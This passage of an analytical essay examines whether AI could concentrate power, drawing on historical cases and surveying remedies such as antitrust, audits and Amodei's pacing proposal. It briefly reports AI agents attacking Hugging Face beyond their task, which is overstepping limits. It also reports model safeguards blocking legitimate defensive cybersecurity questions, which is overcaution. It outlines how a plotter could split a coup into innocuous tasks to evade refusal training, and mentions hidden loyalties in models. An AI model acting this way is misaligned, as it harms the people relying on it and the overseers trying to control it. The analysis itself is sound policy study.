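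Lewis Mumford (1964) had already described something close to it in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*. He thought two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the first kingdoms of the ancient Near East. Democratic technics was small in scale and stayed under the direction of the farmer or craftsman who used it. Authoritarian technics was centralised and immensely productive, and its first machines were made of people, such as the work armies that built the pyramids. These machines were weak because the people in them could disobey, and Mumford believed automation had "at last" overcome this weakness. He expected people to accept the new system because of a "magnificent bribe", an abundance of goods for everyone who agreed to take only what the system offered.

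Both writers were too early. Arendt relied on a 1968 forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". She introduced it with the words "we know", though a few pages earlier she had criticised strategists who start with a hypothesis and soon treat it as a fact. Nearly sixty years later, armies still consist mostly of people. Six years after Mumford's essay, about 400,000 workers went on strike at General Motors for more than two months.

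These failures are a good reason to distrust any predicted date for when rulers will stop depending on people. They don't refute the argument, which is about what would happen if machines could replace human helpers. The argument is also old, which makes it less likely that AI companies invented it to make their products seem important.

### Four earlier concentrations of power

Theories alone can't establish how AI compares with past concentrations of power. The four cases below give some idea of what has happened before, though they aren't a representative sample.

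| | People it needed | Time taken to gain control | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Refinery and railway workers | About ten years to reach some 90% of American refining | Mainly fuel and lighting | The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911 |
| The company town of Pullman, near Chicago | Factory workers | About four years, to build the town | Work, housing, shops and church | A court ordered the company to sell the town in 1898 |
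| Radio in Nazi Germany | Broadcasters and willing listeners | Months | News and entertainment | Allied armies defeated the regime in 1945 |
| East Germany's Stasi | Full-time staff and informants | Decades | Nearly all of life | Citizens occupied its offices in 1989 and 1990 |

### Do rulers still need people?

Technology has long been reducing the number of helpers a ruler needs. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men. Software that let 100 secret policemen do the work of 1,000 would continue this trend.

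The best-known case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. It describes a future in which people and organisations keep control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's work.

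If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a ruler will still need people who could refuse an order, but he might need very few. Suppose a tax office replaces 10,000 clerks with software and 50 supervisors. People still control the software, but a minister who wants to use tax records against his opponents now has to win over 50 people instead of thousands. Each supervisor has far more influence than a clerk had, so a few brave ones could stop him. But he would also find it much easier to fill 50 posts with loyalists.

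The case that this danger is new is strongest if rulers no longer need anyone else's labour. Forethought's researchers and *The Intelligence Curse* both argue that existing protections, such as strikes, would then lose much of their force. A court could still rule against a president in that position, but if he controlled the machines that carried out its rulings, the constitution would become what Madison called a "parchment barrier", a written limit that does not restrain power in practice.

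Rulers have always needed people, though technology has sometimes let them manage with fewer. The claim that they could manage with none is a forecast, and it assumes more than a robot army. Such an army would need electricity, spare parts and chips, perhaps from foreign factories. The ruler would still depend on people unless machines replaced them along that whole supply chain.

### How fast can control grow?

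Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society slowly because a technology has to pass through several stages first. Narayanan illustrates these stages in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses them is a product. Early adoption is when individuals make simple apps with the product, and adaptation is when people change how they do things because of it. Electricity is a useful precedent. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after many had reorganised around electric motors.

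In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. The rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue gives this reply some support, but a company can buy a lot of AI before it reorganises any of its work.

For the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the fundamental question about AI is whether it is normal. But the average speed of adoption may matter less for the concentration of power than this suggests. The Nazis gained control of German radio quickly because the previous government had already centralised it. Similarly, a government that took over a handful of AI developers would control services that huge numbers of people already use. Plotters would also need AI in only a few places, such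 as the army and the police, however slowly other professions adopted it.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is therefore a better reason to doubt that workers will suddenly lose their leverage than to doubt that a small group could seize power. It still gives some reason to doubt a seizure of power, because a general who can't predict what a weapon will do has good reason not to use it.

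Past rates of adoption can be checked against records, but a leap in capability that leaves one developer far ahead is a forecast. A single product can't settle which view is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor caution people against adopting their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment. By the same reasoning, one very impressive model wouldn't refute it.

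### How much of life can one system reach?

Some earlier organisations also reached into several areas of life at once. The company that owned the town of Pullman made railway carriages and rented houses to many of its workers. When it cut wages by about a quarter in the depression that began in 1893, it didn't lower rents. Workers who couldn't pay their rent owed money to the same company that had cut their wages. Communist parties reached much further, into factories, schools and newspapers across whole countries.

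Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also emphasise continuity. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they describe AI as another stage in an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago and has been much messier than anyone could have foreseen. They think it is a mistake to see large models as future agents with their own motives.

The newer feature is that one trained model can do many different jobs. A communist party relied on teachers, editors and factory managers, who understood its orders differently and sometimes ignored them. If one model marked essays, sorted job applications, comforted lonely people and drafted laws, its developer could use a single update to change how it did all four jobs.

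Madison's concern about powers in the same hands also applies to AI. He wanted each branch of government to have "a will of its own". If a legislature, a ministry and a court all relied on the same model to draft, enforce and interpret the law, they would keep their separate budgets and legal powers. But a bias in the model could influence all three in the same direction, and none would be well placed to notice it.

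Offices, homes, schools and governments already use general chatbots, but control over all those areas by one company is still hypothetical. Customers use several developers' models, and a school that uses a chatbot may ignore much of its advice. To gain such control, a company would have to win most of the market, and people would have to defer to its model. The forecast therefore depends as much on competition and human habits as on what AI can do.

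### Can people undo it?

All four cases in the table ended only because people could still act against them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the thousands of police and soldiers waiting did not shoot. Within two months, crowds were entering Stasi offices. This fits La Boétie's argument that tyrants fall when people stop obeying them, although it also mattered that Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

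Breaking up concentrated power can leave its holders with much of their advantage. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller received shares in the new companies and became even richer as their prices rose. Competition had already reduced Standard's share of refining before the ruling, as rivals developed new oilfields.

Long-lasting domination isn't new either. Egypt had pharaohs for most of three thousand years, and serfdom survived in Russia until 1861. The claim about AI is stronger, because it concerns a regime that nobody could ever remove. This claim depends more on forecasts than the other three points of comparison do. Machines would have to replace nearly all human cooperation and remain obedient to the regime, and there would have to be no outside rival strong enough to overthrow it.

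Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, the concentration of power is a far more important risk than the catastrophes people associate with *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do serious harm, partly because central control of AI would concentrate power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of their view, argues that attempts to stop advanced AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. However, a reviewer in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of present AI, such as misinformation and lost jobs.

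The AI Futures Project objects to calling some dangers speculative and then giving them low priority. The objection is especially strong for permanent rule by a few, because proof would come too late to prevent it. But the objection doesn't show how likely such rule is, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify taking control of AI. People who fear permanent rule would then have to ask whether they could ever take that control back from the government.

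## What could keep power dispersed, and at what cost?

Even ordinary oversight of AI companies can shift power to governments. 80,000 Hours warns that such oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Most remedies take power from one group and give some of it to another, so choosing a remedy depends partly on which group people have more reason to fear.

### Competition law and public compute

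Competition law restrains a dominant company by letting courts and regulators block its mergers, ban its exclusive contracts or break it up. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed. The case had taken almost five years to reach that ruling, a long time in an industry where the leading model changes every few weeks. The government had brought it in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

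Competition law also works better against unfair conduct than against high fixed costs. If a court split a frontier developer into three, each part would still have to pay the full cost of training a frontier model, and two of them might soon stop trying. If all three survived, the race between developers might speed up.

Public compute deals with the cost directly, because a government buys chips and lets universities, small firms or public bodies use them cheaply. California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Britain already has Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It has about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Researchers can use it to study other people's models, but they could hardly train a competing model on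 it. Officials would have to decide who could use a much larger cluster, and they might turn down their critics. Nvidia would probably gain another large customer.

### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights limits the developer's power over users, who can keep using their own copies if the developer changes its prices or terms. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones, which means many customers already have this protection.

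But the developer can't take the model back from a criminal either. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can at least watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Delaying the release helps if defenders can use the time, for example to fix software flaws the model can find. It helps less with biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take much longer to develop.

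Safeguards on closed models can also hinder the people they are supposed to protect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because the models' safeguards blocked many cybersecurity questions. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. Anthropic could solve this by giving trusted defenders fuller access, but then Anthropic would decide whom to trust.

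### Taxes, shares and common data

Sections 108 and 162 to 164 of *Magnifica Humanitas* are about sharing AI's benefits, including its income and the data it depends on. Taxes and public shareholdings would limit the power owners get from their wealth. So far these are mostly proposals.

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies might pay people less than they hope. If it owned 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when its shares began trading, the stake would be worth $100 billion, or about $290 for each American. The yearly payout would be far smaller. If the shares carried no votes, the fund would have no say in what the company did.

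Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaskans could cope because most had other income. People who lived on an AI dividend would be much more exposed to a governor's decision. Their government would also have a reason to protect the AI companies that funded the dividend, even from safety rules.

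Communities can also hold data in common. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of the Māori language from volunteers and built its own speech-recognition system. It has kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to a large technology company. This gives speakers of a small language some bargaining power, though not much influence over companies that already hold most of the English-language internet. A data pool free for anyone to use might even help those companies most, since they have the most compute.

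### A say for workers and communities

In sections 108 and 156, Leo also asks who has a say over how AI is used. German law gives employees some say. They can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. The council may also bring in an expert to assess an AI system. Unlike an open model or a tax, these rights limit a manager's power over the people who use or work under the software.

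Many German workplaces have no works council, and most workers elsewhere have no comparable right. A council also represents people who already have jobs, so it might accept software that replaces next year's recruits if the company promises to keep its present staff.

Towns have a similar problem. If rich towns refuse data centres, companies may build them in poorer ones that need the tax revenue. A local veto gives residents some power over the building, but not over how a company in another state uses the computers inside it.

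### Audits and disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and disclosure rules reduce that advantage. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

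The main argument for outside audits is that a company writing its own report can leave things out. Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside checks on developers, while California's AB 1405 concerns the auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct. In the White House Accord, six companies promised external audits, but courts cannot enforce the promise.

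Audits need a good deal of preparation. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes them, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the plan is a sequence of steps "with unstated prerequisites". For example, an auditor can't certify that a model is unable to help make a weapon until somebody has decided how to test for that.

The European Union has some of the strongest powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

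An official who can withdraw a model has power over its users as well as its developer. A government could threaten to ban a model because its developer refused to help with surveillance, and claim the reason was safety. The danger is smaller if the government has to publish its evidence and the developer can appeal to an independent court.

### AI that refuses to help seize power

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup, developers could train it to refuse as well. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should think and behave. It tells Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it fairly, whether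 courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

This remedy could limit both executives and heads of state, and it acts when a plotter needs help. But a model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. A plotter could also divide a coup into harmless-looking jobs, such as drawing up a guard rota or booking lorries, and give each to a separate copy of the AI. The January version of the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all its specialised ones, and Anthropic can rewrite it. 80,000 Hours suggests testing whether such rules hold up against people who want help with a power grab, training AI to follow the law, and checking models for secret loyalties.

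If the rules work, they give software a veto over human decisions. An AI might mistake a lawful emergency order for a coup and refuse to move troops. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September treated restrictions trained into Claude as a form of manipulation, so a company that builds in such refusals may lose defence contracts. A legislature could remove much of this difficulty by deciding which orders military AI must refuse, as it already does for soldiers, because the developer would then not be imposing its own opinion.

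### More developers or fewer?

Preventing domination seems to require many AI developers, but misuse seems easier to prevent when there are only a few, closely supervised. Suppose each developer has a 3% chance each year of letting a model that could help make a biological weapon reach the wrong people. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails in a year is about 9% with three developers and 46% with 20.

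However, a low risk of misuse doesn't necessarily require a small number of developers, because better supervision can make up for larger numbers. If it reduced each developer's risk from 3% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure among 20 developers would be just under 10%, nearly the same as among three developers at 3% each. These figures are invented, and supervising 20 companies that well would be expensive.

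Having more developers also protects people from companies better than it protects them from governments. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, but so can a president who wants AI for unlawful surveillance, and he needs only one company to agree. If each developer had a 20% chance of agreeing, he would find a willing one about half the time with three developers and almost always with 20. To protect themselves from a government, people need laws on what it may do with AI, and courts and legislators able to enforce them.

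Even with good supervision, it can be hard to decide who should have access to a powerful model. In 2026 Anthropic formed Project Glasswing, an exclusive consortium that used its Claude Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important digital infrastructure. Limiting access made sense as a way to keep the model from criminals, but it also gave Anthropic the power to choose which organisations would be protected first. Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, warns that the consortium could break antitrust law and become a front for an illegal cartel, and she calls for regulatory oversight.

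80,000 Hours proposes wide access to the best capabilities where that is safe. Where it isn't, it proposes giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, so that no single organisation has much stronger AI than all the others. It also recommends building data centres in democracies outside the United States and protecting whistleblowers. Some measures reduce both dangers. For example, an audit that looks for tampering with a model's aims could reveal a loyalty inserted by an executive or by another AI. But each additional body with access is another place from which a model could leak.

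### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His essay, published in September, is a good test of the conflict because it asks the leading companies to work together. He calls for action now because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly by helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could go beyond the task it had been given.

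He doesn't propose to stop training, according to a summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, and his plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to uncontrolled acceleration.
3. Democracies seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian states. These could start with bans on clearly dangerous uses and might eventually include a general slowdown, which Amodei thinks unlikely soon.

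The companies need to coordinate because each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. American developers and officials also fear that if only the US slowed down, China would take the lead.

#### Who watches the companies?

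Under Anthropic's version of the first step, evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could improve on self-reporting, because a person who sits beside the engineers may hear about an incident that never appears in a report.

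Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He compares Amodei's plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. If evaluators earned much less than the engineers beside them, they might hope for a job at the company. If they earned about the same, the money would probably come from people invested in the company's success.

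The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that receives about $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep the client happy. Its evaluators may still do honest work, but they would have less reason to hold back criticism if all developers paid a levy to a public body that assigned the evaluators.

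#### Safety pact or cartel?

The second step is legally risky. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Lawfare calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

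On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent.

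Guidance from the authorities could reduce this uncertainty without a general exemption. Lawfare suggests that the US competition agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a narrower case for letting American developers cooperate against rivals that copy their models' abilities. The agencies were already asking for comments on collaboration between competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, responded that a collaboration should be judged mainly by whether it harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, sharing a method for blocking weapons requests should be acceptable, but an agreement to improve products more slowly is much more doubtful. European developers can't ask for an individual exemption,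 because the EU abolished them in 2004.

Whether pacing entrenches the leading developers depends largely on which developers it covers. If the leaders halve their speed while a challenger four months behind continues at full speed, the challenger gains half a month every month and catches up in eight months, unless it depends on copying the leaders. Pacing only the leaders would therefore disperse power, but it might put a less careful developer in front. Pacing the challengers too would prevent that but help keep the present leaders ahead.

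*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, favors a limit on risk rather than speed, enforced by independent assessors. A challenger could then advance as fast as it liked if it was careful enough. The proposal's example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at 1% for a year would still run a total risk of about 11%. Nobody can yet measure such a risk accurately, so the assessors would have a great deal of discretion.

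By the end of 2026 the plan had more support from companies than from governments. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules. The blogger also thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race too.

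### Do safety rules favour incumbents?

The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies, and that pacing AI development would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

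The cost of compliance is one reason to take the charge seriously. If obeying a safety law cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence from another industry. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The effect had faded overall by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

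Legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York did with the $500 million threshold. Amodei cites these exemptions as evidence that Anthropic has tried to protect small companies. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them. A large customer might well require an exempt supplier to meet the same standards. But a company needs billions of dollars for compute to train a frontier model, so a $10 million compliance bill is unlikely to stop it.

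The leading companies also disagree about regulation, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. If safety laws clearly protected incumbents, the incumbents would probably agree on them.

Requiring approval before release would be riskier for competition than requiring disclosure. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, calls an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. People would fly less if nobody checked aircraft, but a start-up with six months of money left can't wait a year for approval. Deadlines for the regulator and public funding for small companies' tests would help.

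The charge is strongest against a private agreement between the leading developers. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates because these exposed any member that secretly charged less. A safety agreement also needs a way to catch cheats, so inspections alone can't show whether it protects the public or the companies. Who sets the terms matters more, because developers who chose the pace themselves and defined who counted as "frontier" could easily favour themselves. A legislature could instead set the limits, give them an expiry date, have officials attend the companies' talks, and forbid discussion of prices or customers. That would slow the talks and bring back the danger of political interference, but voters can at least remove the legislators.

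### Which power does each remedy reach?

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each remedy could limit four kinds of power. Few of the remedies do much to limit the power of governments, so a law that gives officials more control over AI companies should also limit how those officials may use AI.

| Remedy | Developers over users and rivals | Employers and owners over workers | Governments over citizens | A small group seizing control |
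|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Strong but slow | Little | Little | Some, by preserving rivals |
| Public compute | Some, if large enough | Little | Little, and could add to it | Little |
| Open-weight models | Strong over users | Little | Little, since governments can use them too | Mixed, since they help both defenders and attackers |
| Taxes and shared ownership | Little | Some, by spreading income | Little, and could add to it | Little |
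| Data held in common | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Workers' and communities' say | Little | Strong where the law supports it | Little | Little |
| Audits and disclosure | Strong if independent | Little | Some, if they cover official use | Some, by finding hidden loyalties |
| AI that refuses to help seize power | Some | Little | Some | Strong if the training works and lasts |
| Pacing | Mixed, and could entrench the leaders | Some, by allowing time to adapt | Little | Some, by making a sudden lead less likely |
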